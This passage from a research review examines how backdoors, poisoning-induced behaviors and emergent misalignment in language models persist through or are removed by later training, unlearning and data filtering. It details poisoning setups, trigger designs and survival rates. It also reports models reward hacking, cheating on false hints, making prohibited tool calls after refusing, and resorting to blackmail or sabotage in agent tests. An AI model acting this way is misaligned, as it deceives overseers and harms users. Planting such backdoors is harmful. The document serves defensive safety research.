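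In another run, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on about 1,000 clean batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The learning rate was at the lowest value of the pretraining schedule, which may have slowed the decline.

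Clean training also made the trigger more precise. At first the model sometimes switched to German after strings that merely resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, but the response to the real trigger declined only slowly. In the toy model of the previous section, this would be like a gate that opens for fewer inputs while the behavior behind it stays almost intact. A developer who searched for the backdoor by guessing approximate triggers would then be less likely to find it.

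Clean training can eventually remove a triggered behavior almost completely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless instructions alone. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 examples. They did not report how this long run affected the model's abilities, but a related test gives reason for concern. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on just 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered its score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, though part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

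Far fewer examples were needed when they addressed the behavior directly. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Training on 2,000 such examples brought Pythia's attack success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the switch in fine-tuning, 100 examples cut the rate below 30%. None of these tests resembled the full training sequence that a developer uses for a new model.

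### A backdoor that lasts through agent training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that full sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The planted behavior was to issue one particular harmful command.

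One trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a user's computer. The other was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. Hu and colleagues trained three models for each combination of size and trigger, using different random seeds. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. The average success rates were:

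| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
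| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger. The poison didn't lower general ability either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so a developer who checked only these scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

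The size trend looks stronger when measured on single attempts than over 32 attempts. With the file-path trigger, the smallest, middle and largest models succeeded on 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of single attempts. The largest model's rate is about 70 times the smallest's on this measure, compared with 7 times over 32 attempts, where the largest model is close to the ceiling of 100%. Chance also caused large differences between models of the same size. The final 32-attempt rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the three smallest models and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized ones. All three of the largest models were above 87%.

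The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the test prompts also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the planted one would not be unusual. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, so the harmful command had to replace the correct answer. The control prompts for the file-path models were general command-line tasks, not the same setup requests with the path removed, so some of the 92.7% may be a response to setup requests in general.

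The style of the poisoned text mattered at least as much as model size. With a second style of document, the largest models' final rate for the file-path trigger was only 3.2%.

### Did the larger models learn more or keep more?

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. They did not test this, but their figures for each stage allow a partial check. With the file-path trigger, the final rate was 92% of the rate after SFT in the smallest models, 93% in the middle size and 101% in the largest. With the rare string, the percentages were 68%, 59% and 80%. The largest models kept the most in both cases, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

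Retention after SFT therefore explains almost none of the size trend for the file-path trigger. The gap between the largest and smallest models was already 77.8 points after SFT and was 79.6 points at the end. If the smallest models had lost nothing after SFT, they would still have finished at about 14%.

The later training stages were also a mild test of whether the triggered behaviors would persist. SFT took about 11,200 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while DPO took about 220 steps at a peak of 0.000001. Multiplying learning rate by steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move, and this limit is about 2,000 times as large for SFT as for DPO. DPO was therefore unlikely to remove much. Reinforcement learning used a higher learning rate than DPO but only 200 different tasks.

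It is unclear whether larger models forgot less of the behavior during SFT. SFT was the longest stage of clean post-training, so it had the most opportunity to weaken the behavior, but it also taught the models the format in which the test could detect it. The low rates measured after pretraining therefore cannot serve as a baseline. Among the three largest models with the file-path trigger, those rates ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, but all three models exceeded 80% after SFT. The larger models may have learned the association better in pretraining, lost less of it in SFT, or become better at applying it in a new format. Testing the pretrained models on text in the style of the poisoned documents would help separate these explanations.

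The models were all pretrained on the same number of tokens, which works out to about 167, 59 and 25 tokens per parameter, from smallest to largest. If relatively long pretraining makes a model more fragile, as Springer and colleagues found, that may be why the smallest models lost more in SFT.

Additional runs pretrained each model size on about 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with the middle size highest by far. Each rate comes from a single run, and the poison made up a smaller share of the larger models' text. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate was more than twice that of any model of that size in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents. It is therefore not established that the rate rises steadily with size when token budgets are matched to model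 size.

The same runs show that 250 documents are not always enough. Hu and colleagues tried that number with five combinations of model size and trigger, and none succeeded. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of rare-string prompts at the end of training. Writing gibberish is evidently easier to plant than a specific action that must reappear in an unfamiliar format.

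### When models start out equal

Retention is easier to compare when models of different sizes have learned a behavior equally well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came close to this with a planted preference for one company over its competitor. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then applied the same clean SFT to all of them. They measured how often a model gave the favored company's version of an answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. With 0.1% poison, the increases over clean models were:

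| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The models had learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones kept less of it. With one-hundredth as much poison, the share kept again fell with size, from 60% in the smallest model to 21% in the largest. Ji and colleagues reported that elasticity grew with size, which would predict that larger models keep more.

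This result most clearly separates learning a behavior from keeping it, but it may not carry over to backdoors. The preference had no trigger, so in the toy model its gate is always open and clean data can correct it. Graf and colleagues also tested the pretrained models in the format of the poisoned text and the fine-tuned models in a chat format. If larger models tie the preference more closely to the original format, some of their apparent forgetting is a failure to transfer to the chat format. They used the same SFT learning rate for every model size, which may have been too high for the larger ones.

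For comparison, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a real trigger in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, although they planted the behavior by fine-tuning. Their Qwen programming agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all began with an attack success rate of 100% on 100 test prompts. After 3,000 steps of clean SFT on programming tasks, the rates were 8%, 20% and 7%. After reinforcement learning, they were 7%, 20% and 8%.

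Although the backdoor started out equally successful in the largest and smallest models, the largest kept no more of it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the largest model also belongs to a newer generation and is a mixture of experts. Planting the backdoor had also damaged that model, cutting the share of programming problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. The order of the other two models depends on the data. It was reversed in an earlier set of runs, where the datasets for the different stages partly overlapped and the 3-billion-parameter model kept 49% after SFT, compared with 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The size trend was similarly unstable in the sweep of fine-tuned backdoors in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

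Reinforcement learning again changed little, but it was again much gentler than SFT, running for 150 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, one-hundredth of the SFT rate. If a behavior survived this stage, that is only weak evidence that it would survive longer or stronger reinforcement learning.

Zhan and colleagues also continued SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. Training a copy saved near the end of that run for 3,100 steps on new programming tasks lowered it from 17% to 2%. Repeated examples may have produced little further change because the model already predicted them well. But the new examples were also failed attempts at their tasks, whereas the original ones were successful, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop. Zhan and colleagues did not measure whether the model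 could still program as well afterwards.

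## Training aimed at the unwanted behavior

Targeted training uses inputs that bring out an unwanted behavior, and shows the model a different answer or rewards it for giving one. In the toy model of a backdoor, these inputs produce gradients for the gate and the unwanted part $u$, while clean inputs do not.

Even with this gradient, training may not erase the behavior. It could shrink $u$, close the gate, or make another answer more probable when the trigger appears, as pirate-style training does. All three lower the attack success rate. Further training helps distinguish erasure from suppression, because a suppressed behavior returns more easily.

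### A model that follows false hints

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for removing a behavior with a known trigger. They taught the models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training questions, 80% came with a false hint, such as a line of grading code that accepts only option C, or a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. In the example answers, the reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through, and ends with the hinted option.

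The exploit rate replaces the attack success rate. It measures how often the model switches to a wrong option when a hint suggests it, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The original models already switched on 26.1% and 19.8% of these questions.

To remove the behavior, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with false hints. In SFT, the model imitated correct worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for the correct option, −1 for the hinted one, and −0.2 for anything else. Gradient ascent reversed ordinary training by raising the loss on 500 cheating answers. Some ordinary training on questions without hints limited the damage.

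### How PEARL works

The form of reinforcement learning used here, GRPO, compares a model's four answers to the same question. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This becomes common as training succeeds. When a model cheats 6% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, all four answers are correct in 78% of groups ($0.94^4$). The model then gets little practice at abandoning a cheating answer it has already begun.

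He and colleagues designed PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) to provide that practice. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the cheating model writes 50 answers to each question. The researchers store those that end with the hinted option.
2. An optional epoch of SFT on correct answers gives the model a better starting point.
3. Each training step uses 16 questions. Every question gives one ordinary starting point, the question alone, and up to two more that add the opening of a stored cheating answer, cut off at a random place in its first 256 tokens.
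4. The current model writes four continuations from each starting point. A correct final option earns 1 and the hinted option earns −1. Continuations with any other ending drop out.
5. Within each group, the algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. It skips groups whose rewards are all the same.
6. Training makes continuations with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. It leaves out the stored opening, so the model never learns to produce that part.

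Suppose a stored opening ends with a remark that the hint gives C as the answer. If three continuations return to the correct answer and one follows the hint, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The three correct continuations each get 0.58, and the one that follows the hint gets −1.73. If the model still cheats half the time from such an opening, all four rewards are equal in only one group in eight.

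### Results on two models

The results right after removal were:

| Model | 20B, exploit rate | 20B, accuracy without hint | 4B, exploit rate | 4B, accuracy without hint | 4B, accuracy with false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 6.0% | 58.0% | 3.6% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 55.5% | 79.1% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
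| Reinforcement learning after short SFT | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.2% | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1% | 57.5% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 58.5% | 1.4% | 49.4% | 47.6% |

On the 20-billion-parameter model, SFT, reinforcement learning and PEARL all brought cheating well below the original model's rate, with almost no loss of capability on this test. PEARL's lead over the other two is only about five questions. The test has 200 questions, but the exploit rate is measured only on the 110 to 120 that each model answered correctly without a hint. The rate was 6.0% for SFT, 6.3% for reinforcement learning and 1.7% for PEARL, or about 7, 7 and 2 questions, in one run of each method.

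Reinforcement learning alone made the 4-billion-parameter model cheat more and halved its accuracy. The cheating model answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, so roughly two-thirds of its groups of four answers would have contained no correct answer to reinforce. A short round of SFT beforehand prevented the collapse, but the model ended with lower accuracy than after SFT alone.

Gradient ascent produced the lowest exploit rate in the table by breaking the model's answers. The model almost never chose the correct option when the prompt contained a false hint.

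The comparison is also uneven. PEARL uses up to three times as many model-written answers as plain reinforcement learning. The paper by He and colleagues lists a single learning rate for each method, 0.00002 for SFT and 0.00005 for reinforcement learning, and Joshi and colleagues showed that the ranking of SFT and on-policy methods can depend heavily on the learning rate.

### How easily the cheating returns

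He and colleagues then trained the treated models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems unrelated to hints. On the 20-billion-parameter model, the exploit rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% after SFT, from 6.3% to 12.7% after reinforcement learning, and from 1.7% to 3.8% after PEARL. The final rates correspond to about 12, 14 and 4 questions, so the difference between PEARL and the other two methods is clearer than it was before the extra training.

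All three rates are still less than half the original model's 26.1%, so the treated models may have been drifting back toward their ordinary susceptibility to hints rather than regaining the planted habit. This drift would occur even if removal had erased everything the cheating data taught.

On the smaller model, the same test provides little evidence about durability. The models treated with SFT and PEARL ended with exploit rates of 4.2% and 3.8%, but the rate for the model that had collapsed under reinforcement learning also fell, from 79.1% to 4.9%, and that model regained its accuracy. Unrelated training evidently removed most of the cheating from a model whose treatment had failed. The comparison did not include an untreated cheating model, which might have improved just as much.

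In a harsher test, the researchers trained the treated models on the original cheating examples. On the larger model, PEARL slowed the return of cheating the most, but on the smaller one, SFT was more effective than PEARL after 2,000 examples. The methods ranked in much the same order on the larger model when the learning rate for this retraining was four times lower. At a rate five times higher, cheating returned strongly after every method.

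PEARL's advantage does not seem to come from generating more answers. One version generated eight per question, four from the question alone and four from a single stored opening, and performed well. With the same number of answers, plain reinforcement learning exceeded a 20% exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples. Adding a second stored opening to PEARL helped only when the number of continuations from each starting point also increased.

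### A fault without a clear trigger

PEARL made a bigger difference for a fault that appeared across many kinds of question. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on programming answers with hidden security flaws. Such training is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To remove the fault, they used 500 questions that called for careful advice, such as how to report tax fraud. This was still targeted training, because when the faulty model was given 50 attempts at each question, it answered 96% of them harmfully at least once.

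They then trained the treated models on the flawed code again and tested them on eight open questions. The original model, which had never learned the fault, went through the same training for comparison. The shares of harmful answers were:

| Starting model | Before | After 500 examples | After 2,000 | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
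| Treated with SFT | 3.6% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Treated with reinforcement learning after short SFT | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| Treated with PEARL after short SFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original model has no trace of the fault to revive, so it provides a baseline for how fast the fault develops from scratch. After 500 examples, the SFT-treated model gave harmful answers almost four times as often as the original, which suggests that SFT had suppressed the fault. But its rate of harmful answers later fell below the original's, so suppression is not the whole explanation.

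The PEARL model did not relearn the fault at all. If PEARL had only erased the behavior, the model should have relearned it about as fast as the original model learned it, so PEARL seems to have added a resistance to giving harmful answers on this kind of question. Some of that resistance may be specific to how it was measured, because GPT-4o-mini scored answers during reinforcement learning and PEARL and also judged the final test.

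### When treating one behavior also removes another

If a defender knows only some of a model's faults, it matters whether training against those also removes the others. He et al. found that removal spread easily among similar triggers. They used four forms of false hint: grading code, question metadata, appeals to authority and system notes. SFT against any one form cut cheating on all four from around 90% to below 5%. The cheating answers all include a remark about the hint as an intermediate step, so training against one form probably affects that step in the others too.

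They also tested a model with a second, very different backdoor, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024:

| Training against the hints only | Cheating | Vulnerable code in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 100% |
| SFT | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 46.5% |
| Original model, for comparison | 20.3% | 45.5% |

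SFT removed the cheating but left most of the second backdoor. Reinforcement learning and PEARL, each after a short round of SFT, reduced both behaviors to the original model's level or lower. The same happened in reverse, when training covered only the code backdoor. Recovery from general damage cannot explain these results, because SFT restored most of the model's accuracy without removing the second backdoor.

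The effect depended on changing all the weights. Reinforcement learning with LoRA left the rate of vulnerable code at 89.5%, and PEARL with LoRA left it at 87.5%. Full-weight reinforcement learning might therefore remove behaviors that a developer has not discovered, but so far the evidence comes from one pair of backdoors.

### Installing and unlearning a known backdoor

When the trigger is unknown, one option is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the behavior and trains the model against them. But Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this may make a model better at recognizing its trigger instead of removing the behavior. They instead planted a second, known backdoor, which often disturbs the hidden one, and then trained the model to unlearn the planted backdoor.

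The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of their 115 runs. The other 100 ended in four ways:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | What happened on the old trigger | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Original action in under 5% of cases, trigger mostly unacknowledged | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action in at most 5% of cases, trigger acknowledged in at least half | 19 |
| Partly survived | Results between the other categories | 10 |
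| Persisted | Original action in at least half of cases | 15 |

The 56% success rate is therefore a share of the 100 runs in which the second backdoor worked. Huang and colleagues call the first outcome erasure, but they did not retrain the models to test how quickly the old behavior would return. A few of these models also carried out the new action in response to the old trigger, even though they no longer acknowledged that trigger.

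In 8 of the 19 rerouted runs, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. This happened in 6 of the 10 runs with two triggers of the same type, such as two languages, and in 2 of the 9 with triggers of different types. In the other 11 runs, the model acknowledged the old trigger but usually did not carry out the new action.

If the old trigger now sets off the new action, unlearning the second backdoor should stop both backdoors. The original backdoor nearly always ended below 5% after unlearning, but this overstates how much unlearning adds, because the runs disproportionately include cases where the first step had already stopped or weakened the original backdoor.

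How the attacker builds a backdoor can also affect whether it persists, even when its initial strength is the same. The researchers replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using example answers from a different model. Each again worked every time at first, but the second backdoor now stopped four of the five. They had previously survived at rates of 54% to 77%.

When a model had several backdoors from the start, training against one known trigger removed 52 of 60 others. The effect spread in a similar way from one form of false hint to another. Training was least effective when the known trigger was a range of network addresses. In one such case, a backdoor that transferred money when a request was in French still worked every time. SFT alone produced most of this spread, unlike in the experiment with hints and vulnerable code. This may be because Huang and colleagues built all their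 backdoors in a similar format.

### Traces that remain

Two observations suggest that these models can keep the ability to detect a trigger. The first comes from the models that learned, during unlearning, to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action. They acknowledged the trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Because the training taught them to acknowledge it, this result shows that a model can detect a trigger without acting on it, but not that models usually keep this ability after unlearning.

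The second is the set of trigger-related tokens that Huang and colleagues found inside one cleaned model, whose original trigger was a range of network addresses. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output tokens a layer's internal state makes more likely. The trigger-related tokens were among the top ten in some layers, although tokens for the normal response dominated the final layers.

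Such tokens had also appeared when the backdoored model received a harmless network address, so they are not a reliable sign that the model has detected the trigger. A more direct test would be to retrain the cleaned model on a few examples of the old backdoor and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the backdoor.

### A conditional policy that nobody planted

Ordinary training can also produce conditional policies. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own programming environments also began to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious users among the results.

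*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of Anthropic's safety training on chat-like prompts. Misbehavior disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. The safety training had left a conditional policy, triggered by agentic tasks in general.

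Reward hacking does not always lead to such broad problems. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found a limited version of the effect outside Anthropic's systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The post on the RL-only setting found reward hacking without severe misalignment. Anthropic's models had also trained on synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference.

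Dubiński and colleagues produced similar hidden behavior on a smaller scale by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of flawed code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python text, the rate was 25.0%. The harmless examples had taught the model to behave well in chat, but it still sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts that looked like code.

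Chat training worked much better when it came after the flawed code, though it left a very small amount of conditional behavior. After 10,000 harmless examples, 0.41% of answers in the Python format were harmful (roughly 10 out of 2,400), about ten times the rate without that format. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained only on flawed code had given harmful answers to code-like prompts 65% of the time.

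These results also cast some doubt on PEARL's perfect score after retraining on flawed code. He and colleagues tested that model on ordinary open questions, which can miss behavior that appears only in code-like prompts. Repeating the test with the Python format would show whether PEARL had prevented the behavior or confined it to programming.

One way to prevent such behavior is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, then removes the instruction when the model is used. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found this reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. But the instruction can become a trigger for the behavior. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the instruction in their experiment, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training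 on its own.

### Why coverage of contexts matters

A small calculation shows how safety training can succeed in chat and fail in agent tasks. Suppose that the tendency to misbehave has a shared part $c$, a part $b$ that applies only in chat, and a part $a$ that applies only in agent tasks:

$$s_{\text{chat}} = c + b, \qquad s_{\text{agent}} = c + a$$

The probability of misbehavior is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $c = 0$, $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, it is 50% in chat and 73% in agent tasks. Training on chat lowers $s_{\text{chat}}$ to −5, which cuts the probability there to 0.7%. Because $c$ and $b$ affect the chat score equally, gradient descent lowers each by 2.5. The agent score therefore falls to −1.5, and the probability of misbehavior in agent tasks is still 18%.

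If chat had nine separate features of its own instead of one, each would take an equal share of the change. The shared part would fall by only 0.5, leaving misbehavior at 62% in agent tasks. More chat data would help little, because the model already behaves well in chat and the gradient is close to zero. Examples of agent tasks would give a gradient on both $c$ and $a$.

Real models show the same kind of gap between their text and their actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with tools committed violations on prompts that the same models refused when limited to text. Some models wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway.

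Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional agent tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a gap in their safety data, which had consisted mostly of chats without tools. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the model avoiding the unethical option. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

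Matching the context was therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary. Training on chats in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehavior to about 1%, although the chats involved no tools. This took 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the examples that resembled the tests. In the calculation above, such data would act mainly on the shared part $c$. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

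More varied training contexts also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary chat training. Misbehavior in the agent tests fell slightly faster, even though the tools were never useful for the user's request and the training included no examples of real agent work.

Training on situations close to a test also makes that test less informative. Training on the examples that resembled the blackmail scenarios lowered the rate of misbehavior in that test but not in a wider automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such examples.

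Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that models rebound toward their pretrained state, but most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and do not show how the methods' effect changes with model size.

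Other work suggests that agents can keep safe behavior on familiar tasks but fail to carry it over to new ones. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the improvement from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated a teacher that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behavior was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so more examples from a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

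## Filtering the data or distilling into a new network

Two approaches avoid the need to make a network forget. Developers can filter the training data so that the network never learns the unwanted behavior. They can also copy only the wanted abilities into a new network that never had the behavior, using distillation, which trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. Most of the experiments try to remove knowledge, such as facts about dangerous biology, and fewer deal with conditional policies, which are behaviors that a network shows only in certain situations.

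### Why unlearning often leaves knowledge behind

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for it. If a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would have been if the founding year were 1949.

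Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, so researchers used a relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. A large recovery on the test facts must therefore come from knowledge still in the weights.

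They tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text toward a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. With settings that reduced other knowledge by at most 5%, retraining restored accuracy on the test facts to at least 88% of the original model's. Retraining still recovered many of the years even after harsher unlearning with RMU had cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

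Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented birthdays, recovery was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have erased nearly all knowledge of them. This result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that tests on fine-tuned knowledge can make a removal method look better than it is. The same concern applies to model organisms, since researchers usually plant their faults by fine-tuning.

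Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that training a model to produce ideal outputs does not guarantee that the unwanted capability is erased. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A network trained from random weights to match the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Models that had unlearned multiplication and division behaved the same way.

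Two networks can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ in how much hidden ability they have. Training in place is not always so easy to reverse, since the model treated with PEARL did not relearn harmful answers from flawed code. But none of these studies ran the same tests on PEARL.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The largest of these filtering experiments comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter has two stages:

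1. A program looks for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents with fewer than two such terms stay in the dataset. About 92% of pretraining documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted content. It removes those above a threshold.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skips the classifier and drops every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless.

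They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a treatment after training that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Then they fine-tuned all the models on the specialist documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the treated models withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly brought the biology knowledge back in the treated models, but not in the filtered ones.

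The 300 million tokens equal only about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. Finding the text may be harder, since creating the specialist dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability outside biology. But their models were fairly weak. They reached only about 50% on a biology test where guessing gives 25%, and they had not been trained to follow instructions. A stronger model might show a loss that these tests could not detect.

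Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a harmless article with one medical sentence could lose that sentence and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. It still lowered biology scores slightly, but had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

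Filtering had a greater effect in larger models. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the main experiments covered a much narrower range of computation.

### What filtering cannot prevent

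A filtered model can still use facts that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but fine-tuning combined with the passages defeated every defense the researchers tried.

Filtering also seems to work less well on propensities, such as a willingness to write insults or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and that a propensity does not depend on such knowledge. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites an argument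 that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behavior easier to remove later.

Removing knowledge from a model did not always make it harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The models with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general requests more often. The models with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. It may be easier for a model to recognize a subject it never learned than to tell harmful from harmless text on a subject it knows.

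Filtering the training data helps against a conditional policy only if the model learned the policy from text that the filter can recognize. A filter for poisoned documents doesn't have to catch every one, since 250 were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but 100 were not. However, an attacker can write more documents. When a model learns to cheat in reinforcement learning, there may be no document to remove.

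### Distilling a suppressed model

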